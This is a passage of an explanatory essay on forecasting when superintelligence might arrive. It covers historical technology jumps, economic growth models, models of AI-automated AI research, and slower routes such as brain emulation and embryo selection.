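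Single features of a product, such as its size or height, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps and 32 of the 39 that exceeded a century. In the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job, only two jumps exceeded ten years and none exceeded a hundred. Nuclear weapons delivered far more explosive energy for their weight, but not clearly more for the money. If superintelligence means being better at almost everything, the six trends are the closer comparison, though six is a small sample.

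The study also covered two cases from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs made no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also made no such jump in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin. However, the researchers had only two earlier years of image recognition results for comparison.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, starting from around ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019). Its finding that 32% of the trends had a large, clear jump is therefore closer to an upper bound than an average. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

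To use these findings in a forecast, we need to know how often jumps happen, which depends on whether we count by year or by data point. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or 1% over a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If ten new AI models set records each year and each had a 1.4% chance, the chance of a jump would be about 13% a year. The 13% figure is probably far too high, because a record set a month after the last one is less likely to be a large jump than a record set a decade after. Davidson had the same difficulty deciding what counts as an attempt.

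The sizes are also hard to apply to AI. Message speeds had barely improved for centuries before the telegraph, so one invention could easily be worth two thousand years of earlier progress. The size of training runs has recently grown by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and a century at that rate would be 56 orders of magnitude, which no invention could deliver. A jump worth five or ten years of recent progress in AI is much more plausible, and it could invalidate a forecast that puts superintelligence ten years away.

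Some inventions also changed the speed of later progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, about 14 times as fast. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. If progress stayed 14 times as fast, a century's worth of progress at the old rate would take about seven years, so a lasting speedup can shorten a forecast more than a single jump does.

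Whether a trend contains a jump can depend on the curve we draw through it. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend eleven times if we expect steady growth, but never if we expect growth to keep accelerating. Economists face the same choice of curve when they study the growth of the world economy.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, modelled the world economy as a series of periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He used estimates of world output going back two million years and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison:

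| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model explains the gap by treating the change from farming to industry as very gradual and still only partly complete.

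Each change made growth roughly 150 to 250 times as fast. After another change that large, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might cause such a change. A century of growth at the rate he observed is fewer than seven doublings, which would then take about four months. If research sped up as much as the economy, a problem that needed another century of work at today's pace would soon be solved.

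To estimate when the next change might come, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts until the economy has grown by a similar factor. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 based on the two earlier economic modes, and 2072 based on the growth of brains. The first two dates had already passed. When he counted only growth within the industrial part of the economy, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. A simpler model gave four dates between 1963 and 2162. Hanson concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century.

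Hanson's range is wide because he had only two changes in the economy to work from, plus an earlier one that he admitted wasn't directly comparable. He published two forecasts in June 1998. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) said that the economy might change to a faster mode within about 50 years, while *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson, 1998) put the change roughly 150 years away, based on a different theory about investment.

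Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, because it dated industry's takeover to around 2060 instead of 2020. He inferred that the method was better at estimating how fast a mode grows than when it arrives.

Later growth has been slower than the preferred model predicted. Growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

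### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Instead of separate modes, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without the random shocks that he also included, the model is:

yearly growth rate = a × (output)^b

If b were zero, the economy would grow at a steady rate. If b is greater than zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite on a definite date:

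years until infinity = 1 / (b × present growth rate)

The theory behind this is fairly conventional. A larger economy can support more people and more research, which produce new ideas, and those ideas make the economy grow further. In Roodman's example, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output. If technology also doubles, output rises fourfold, which leaves much more to invest.

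The full model gave 2047 as the median date of the explosion, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years on either side. The range assumes that Roodman chose the right kind of curve. The model put the chance that growth would never explode at 1 in 10⁶⁹, which is a good reason not to take the model's results literally. Roodman (2026) reports the same median year in a new version of the work.

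Output can't become infinite. Roodman takes the result to mean that the economy is unstable and that the model stops working before the explosion. New ideas take time to spread, and growth could use up natural resources. When he added resources to a simulation, the economy grew rapidly and then collapsed. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, but we can't determine from a growth model whether superintelligence would come before the explosion, cause it, or never come.

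Recent growth is the clearest evidence against the 2047 date. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century, and has grown more slowly since 1990, than Roodman's model predicts. His published projections imply that b is about 0.56, so the economy would have needed to grow by about 6.4% in 2019 to explode in 2047. It actually grew by under 4%, and at that rate the simple formula gives a date around 2070.

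Earlier curves of the same type had similar problems. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. When Hanson fitted an accelerating curve to his data on output, it reached infinity in 2004.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. For most of history, richer societies had more children, and so more people to think of new ideas, but now they have fewer children. On this view, growth would accelerate again if AI could do most research, but we can't tell from the historical record when it will be able to.

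Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also argues in its summary of that work that 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly over the long run and nobody fully understands why. This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't provide a date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

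The early data also can't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few abrupt changes, because there are so few reliable points before about 1500 that both can fit. Roodman's first figure multiplies a guess of four million people by a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year, and his first two data points are 5,000 years apart. Most estimates of output before 1800 are little more than estimates of population. Hanson's figures for the period before farming rest on a handful of population estimates, partly from genetics. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller who defends formal methods concedes that "the data are so bad" that mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

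### Which past cases resemble AI

A waiting time from history is only as good as the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the rate. Davidson compared AI with several. The last column applies his formula to the 70 years since 1956:

| Past cases | Chance in the first year | Median wait from 2026, years |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 119 |
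| The same, cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 369 |
| The same, lowest chance Davidson could justify | 1 in 3,000 | 3,069 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Under 1 in 130 | Over 199 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 239 |

Davidson found the scientific fields the most informative comparison, but his readings of them differ by a factor of 60. He listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. AI research is now almost that old, but this doesn't show that general AI is nearly due, because the list leaves out projects that failed or are still going, and we don't know how many there are.

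Few past technologies have been transformative enough to compare with superintelligence. Davidson counted at most two developments with an effect comparable to general AI, and conceded that there may have been none. Including less similar technologies gives a more precise rate, but that rate may have little to do with AI.

An upper bound from history therefore has to be very loose. Davidson's central estimate gives a 10% chance that general AI will take more than 3,300 years. A forecaster could shorten that by choosing a more optimistic reference class, but others could reject that choice without contradicting the historical record. Growth models give earlier dates because they assume the acceleration will resume.

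The record of past technological progress gives almost no lower bound. Davidson's formula makes next year the most likely year for success, whatever starting chance we choose. The study of jumps shows that long trends sometimes break without much warning, and it doesn't identify any step that must take a minimum time. In 2021, Davidson thought the formula's near-term figures were too high because AI systems were then obviously far from general intelligence. He based that judgment on AI itself, which the method deliberately ignores. He designed it for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that it hasn't yet succeeded.

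Someone who has followed the field can start from the historical rate and adjust it for what AI has done so far. On the 1 in 300 estimate, the odds against general AI within ten years are 369 to 10. For even odds, what we have seen AI do would have to be about 37 times as likely if general AI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. That ratio would have to be 17 on the 1 in 100 estimate and about 9 on the version that counts training runs. Language models that can prove new theorems and speed up AI research could plausibly be evidence that strong, but people who expect the remaining abilities to need data that is slow to collect would put the ratio much lower.

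## Whether AI research by AI removes most of the remaining time

All historical rates of progress come from research done by people. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement in AI also improves the researchers, and work that once took decades might take months. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not account for the possibility that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Short and long estimates differ mainly on whether AI's ability to do AI research will grow faster than the difficulty of that research.

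### Effort against difficulty

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses a toy model to show when AI research by AI would speed up or slow down. One AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After two papers, its software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings can come faster still. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

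Returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips. If S is the level of software and E is all the research ever done on it, then

S ∝ E^r, so E ∝ S^(1/r)

Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research, the amount it does per month also doubles each time, which halves the wait:

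time for next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for last doubling

With r = 2, each doubling of software takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the next two take 0.71 and 0.5 months, and the total stays below 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 months, however many doublings there are. With r = 1.2, the factor is 0.89 and the limit is about 9 months. With r = 0.7, the factor is 1.35, so the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Forethought thinks may be close to what better software and more hardware together achieve in a year now.

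If r stayed above 1, there would be infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Physical limits prevent this, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can run, and the acceleration ends before that, when r drops below 1.

### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (measured by how much data it needs), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

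None of these figures measures what the forecast needs, which is r for general AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which extends the earlier study, starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it step by step:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
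| Developers improve models after the main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers find the easier improvements before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that it is above 1. The adjustments behind this estimate are mostly judgement, and they affect it more than the data do. Without the adjustment that doubles r to account for more capable models, the same steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

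### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips couldn't run a thousand times as many experiments. Past software progress may also have depended on the growth of computing power.

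Forethought has several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, and OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers could also catch design mistakes in advance, stop a run as soon as the result was clear, and work on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompting. These are good reasons to expect progress to continue on fixed hardware, but they don't establish how fast it would be.

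Small experiments are less useful if the best algorithms show their advantage only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop making AI more capable until the developer bought more chips. But the pattern may exist only because researchers expected more computing power and designed for it. They might find different algorithms if they had to work with the chips they already had.

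The forecast depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, was inconclusive. In its August study, Forethought assumed that doubling the research labour raises the pace by only about 23%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power stays fixed. This gives a gentler formula:

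time for next doubling = 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) × time for last doubling

Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but the pace changes much more slowly. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. Even this would overstate the speed-up if each advance required a fixed amount of experimentation, because extra labour would add nothing once every chip was in use.

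Training new models also takes time, often months for the largest. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a run a third as long and leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. When Forethought accounted for training time in its simulation, the results barely changed.

### From automated research to superintelligence

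Forethought's simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much research labour, but Forethought estimates that it would at first speed up software progress only 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. Forethought bases this estimate on small surveys of researchers, simple economic models and its own judgement.

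The simulation also depends on how far training efficiency can rise before it reaches physical limits. Forethought guesses that developers could make training between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. The first two to six orders of magnitude would make AI learn as efficiently as humans. Another four to ten would come from better data and from designs that biology rules out, such as using the same connections in many parts of a network. Forethought calls this its most uncertain estimate.

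It then calculated how much progress AI could make with no additional chips:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years of software progress. At the recent rate of one doubling every three months, six years is 24 doublings. Forethought expects this much progress to turn AI that matches top experts in AI research into AI that is well above human level in many broad fields. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is therefore roughly 24 doublings.

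If the first doubling takes 11 days, which is three months divided by 8, and r stays constant, the gap takes this long to close:

| r | Simple formula | Forethought's gentler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0.7 | 113 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | About 500,000 years | 20 years |

Closing the same gap would take three years at the recent pace of software and hardware improvement. If r is 1 or more, automated research closes it within a year under either formula. If r is well below 1, software progress nearly stops unless companies add chips, so the wait depends on how fast they can buy them. The longest times in the table are not forecasts, because companies would add hardware rather than wait a century.

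The initial speed-up matters as much as r. If the speed-up were 2 instead of 8, every duration in the table would be four times as long, and at r = 1.2 the gentler formula would give about two years.

Physical limits matter more if the gap to superintelligence is wider. If r falls from 1.2 towards zero over Forethought's median estimate of the distance to those limits, 24 doublings take seven or eight months instead of six, but 48 take more than two years. Forethought uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that 48 doublings would produce AI researchers whose lead over the top human expert was three times that expert's lead over a median one. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires a lead only twice as large as the top expert's, but at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the gap could be wider or narrower than 48 doublings.

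Forethought has little confidence in its specific numbers. Its model assumes that no one adds chips, so it probably underestimates the acceleration. But weaker AI may find the easiest improvements before full automation, which would leave less to gain afterwards. In a version of the model where AI's contribution builds up gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because Forethought used higher values of r. Forethought doesn't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

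### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one model that Bostrom proposed, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

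One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites the chip industry's falling research productivity, but each doubling of chip density took only about 14% more research than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If chips had done that research themselves, and doubling their density had doubled the research they did, progress would have accelerated. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, though AI research could turn out to be more like drug research than chip design.

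*Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, gives his other reasons. A single component that is hard to improve can hold back the whole system, and money and physics also limit improvement. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022 without making computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

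The evidence on linear gains is a good reason to reject claims that machines will be a thousand times as intelligent as people. It is a weaker objection to Forethought's forecast, which already assumes that each doubling improves AI by about the same amount. Under that assumption, AI still improves faster if the doublings come faster.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who designed a computer when average people could design hardly anything comparable. Thorstad replies that this might hold at some levels of intelligence but not at all of them, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design the first computer. He also says that Bostrom treated the steady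 improvement of hardware as the result of roughly constant effort, when the effort was rising steeply.

In the comments under Harris's account, Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most work and the proceeds can pay for more AI. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. Another commenter argued that bottlenecks are rarely independent, because researchers who lack data can look for algorithms that need less of it.

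Thorstad is right that nobody has measured r over the whole range an explosion would have to cover. But Chalmers, one of the main people he argues against, imagined a machine as far above the smartest person as that person is above a mouse. Superintelligence as defined here may need only a few dozen doublings, so growth could slow to a stop long before it reached Chalmers's machine and still produce superintelligence within a year or two.

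### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Forethought's formulas describe a time when AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, asked how strong the feedback was in September 2026, when AI did only part of it. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more staff or chips. In their model this requires

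return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points would raise it by about 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more effort yields 1% more efficiency. The feedback would then be just strong enough to sustain itself.

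The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Engineers surveyed for the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, a little under 60% of the strength needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the feedback may be weaker still.

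Their conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. They also list an estimate that all improvements to training combined amount to a tenfold gain each year. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in METR's May survey, is only about 4% a point, which is too little under either estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to it is lower and the threshold is higher.

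METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, makes it more likely that the feedback is getting stronger. It doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In its model, shared improvements can also make progress across the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company's progress is.

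Anthropic's staff polls allow a rough check. Reported productivity gains rose from 4-fold in April to about 12-fold by October. If the company's capabilities index grew at about 29 points a year over those months, as it did earlier in 2026, reported productivity rose about 8% per index point, no faster than before. The polls are weak evidence, and different people answered them. A comparison of research decisions gives more support to the view that the feedback will strengthen. Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

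A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop short of superintelligence. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the cost of that step to nothing, the total cost would only halve, and progress would stall until someone improved the other step.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could improve very quickly at tasks a computer can check, while its judgement in business or politics improved slowly. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Unless AI researchers also find a way for machines to learn from far fewer examples, faster AI research shortens only the part of the remaining time that doesn't depend on collecting data.

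## What sets the outer limit if AI research stalls or is stopped

If AI research stalls because nobody can supply some missing ability, the date of superintelligence would depend on whether people could reach it another way, and if governments stop the research, on how long the stoppage lasted.

### Several routes, but no date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described five possible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, copying a human brain into a computer, improving human biology, connecting brains to computers, and organising people into more capable networks. *SRG 4*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises his conclusion that having several possible routes should make us more confident of getting there eventually.

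An extra route to superintelligence never makes it less likely, but adds little if it would fail for the same reasons as the others. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of success within a century, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three depend on the same discovery, the chance is 50%.

To get a date from this, we would need each route's chance of success by a given date, and Bostrom didn't offer any. He wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that he had no strong opinion on timing. He thought a survey median of 2050 for human-level AI was not "entirely crazy", but that human-level AI could come much sooner or much later.

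He also doubted some of the routes, including brain implants, which he thought were unlikely to produce superintelligence because surgery is risky, our senses already carry information well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. One commenter in the reading group objected that there aren't many routes and that they aren't independent. The commenter thought that organisations probably can't become much more intelligent than they are, and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of far exceeding human intelligence. Another answered that a team of people with steadily better AI has no upper limit on its intelligence, but most of the added intelligence would then come from the AI.

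That leaves two routes that might still work if ordinary AI research stalled, which are copying a brain and selecting for intelligence in people.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works inside, not just how it behaves. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

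*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's three steps for emulating a brain: scan it in enough detail, turn the images into a model, and run the model on powerful enough hardware. He thought gradual progress could achieve all three by very roughly the middle of this century, without any deep theoretical breakthrough. If he is right, emulation is the best candidate for an upper bound, because we already know the steps and can estimate the work they require.

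*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for emulating a brain when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. In the 2025 report's account, researchers first record the activity of a living animal's brain. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, people correct its mistakes, and modellers then fit a simulation to the wiring and the recordings.

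The largest brain fully mapped in this way is the adult fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 610,000 times as many. The largest mapped human sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

We can divide this gap by a rate, as with computing power. Biologists published the first complete wiring diagram, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986, and the fly's followed in 2024. Over about the same period, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If these trends simply continued, the waits would be:

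| Target | Orders of magnitude needed | Average gain per year since 1986 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete map with as many neurons as a human brain | 5.8 | 0.07 | 83 |
| A human brain map for $1 billion | 3.9 | 0.057 | 69 |
| A human brain map for $1 trillion | 0.9 | 0.057 | 16 |

Each of these rates is based on only two data points, and progress could easily be faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI tools make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier ones, which greatly reduces the checking people have to do. But human neurons are larger and more intricate than a young zebrafish's, so they will probably cost more to trace.

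The last two rows differ by more than fifty years solely because of their budgets. A trillion dollars is about what companies now spend on AI data centres in a year, whereas fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If AI stalled and investors moved even part of that money to brain emulation, the map could arrive decades sooner, but we can't use trends in microscopy to predict whether they would.

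Computers are a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating a whole brain would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is close to Bostrom's upper estimate from 1998. The simulation would also fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips. Human neurons have more connections, so the real requirement is probably higher, but large data centres already hold far more chips. Storing the images is harder, since scanning a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression so far could shrink that by a factor of up to 128.

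The most serious difficulty is learning what the neurons do. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals, and about 1% of a mouse's. Researchers can't take as long as they like to image a living brain, as they can with preserved tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. They propose to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then to infer how human neurons behave from their structure alone.

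No one has shown that this inference works. As *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out, even a perfect scan is useless without the rules by which neurons compute and change. Finding those rules may well be the kind of theoretical breakthrough Bostrom hoped to avoid. The physicist Richard Jones argues that a model would have to include individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues think experiments must determine how much detail is needed, so any predicted date for brain emulation has to assume an answer.

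*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates many possible futures with different computing needs, budgets, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. According to the results Hanson quotes in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, if emulation ever arrives, it has a 10% chance of arriving before 2040, 50% before 2059 (Sandberg's abstract gives 2064) and 75% before 2074. Hanson's main complaint is that computing costs in the model soon reach a permanent floor. A brain that is too expensive to run at that floor stays too expensive forever, so the model may leave out many late arrivals.

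The condition "if emulation ever arrives" matters more than the exact years because it excludes every simulated future in which emulation never works. Even the model's latest dates therefore aren't an upper bound.

A successful emulation would also think only about as well as the person whose brain it copied, so it would not be a superintelligence. It could become more capable by running faster, copying itself or researching its own design, which would start a feedback loop like the one AI researchers might create. Bostrom expected work on emulation to produce brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy. Emulation is therefore mainly another route to machine intelligence. It might allow progress to resume if AI research ran out of ideas, but a ban on all software minds would stop it too.

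### Selecting for intelligence

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered what would happen if parents using IVF chose the embryo whose genes predicted the highest intelligence. They concluded that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and that large effects could build up over several generations.

The expected gain from one round is

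gain = average lead of the best embryo × spread of predicted IQ among embryos

Shulman and Bostrom set the standard deviation at 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. The gain is 18.8 points for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand, so parents would need a hundred times as many embryos to roughly double the gain from ten.

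Repeating the selection in each generation would add more. The table assumes that people have children at 25, begin research at about the same age, and always choose the best of ten embryos. It shows the total gain at 11.5 points a round and at a more cautious 6:

| Generations | Gain at 11.5 points each | Gain at 6 points each | Years until they start research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 6 | 25 |
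| 5 | 58 | 30 | 125 |
| 10 | 115 | 60 | 250 |

Even these totals are too high, because each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available for the next, and the calculations assume that selected people have children only with each other. A large change would therefore take well over a century.

The lower column reflects a dispute about how well genes predict intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from 2016 and 2017, put the maximum gain at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos when the prediction relies on common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates about 6 points, even with the best predictor that large genetic studies could produce, and says that existing predictors do much worse. Companies already sell such predictions. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, one of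 them, Herasight, offers a gain of 6 to 9 points and accuses its rival Nucleus of publishing misleading predictions. Children whose parents used these services are still too young to show which estimates are right.

A faster method than ordinary selection wouldn't need to wait for each generation to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* traces this method to a 2009 proposal by Shulman. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, combine them, select among the new embryos and repeat. Several generations would then fit into a fraction of one childhood. The main obstacle is that scientists can't yet reliably make human eggs and sperm this way. If they could by 2040, say, and the repeated selection took five years, the first people it produced would start work around 2070, whereas ordinary selection would take a century or more.

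Public opinion could delay both versions. In surveys between 2004 and 2015, only 13–28% of people approved. Attitudes can change, as they did towards IVF after the first IVF baby was born. A research programme might need only a few thousand exceptional people, in which case it would depend more on whether the procedure was legal somewhere than on whether most families wanted it.

None of these people would be superintelligent in the sense used here. An increase of 115 points is more than seven standard deviations, far outside the range in which anyone has tested what an IQ score means. A commenter in *SRG 4* imagined someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a person might master any one field better than anyone alive, but wouldn't live long enough to master all of them.

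Bostrom expected cleverer people to bring machine superintelligence closer by making faster progress in computer science. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) raised the concern that they might speed up AI research more than safety research, because AI research is easier to divide among many people. If AI had stalled because the remaining ideas were too hard to find, genetic selection might eventually produce people who could find them. But we can't estimate how much sooner a gain of 30 or 60 IQ points would bring superintelligence without knowing how hard those ideas are to find.

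### What governments might forbid

Both of these routes are so slow that they would matter only if AI research stopped. Politicians are now seriously proposing that governments stop it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

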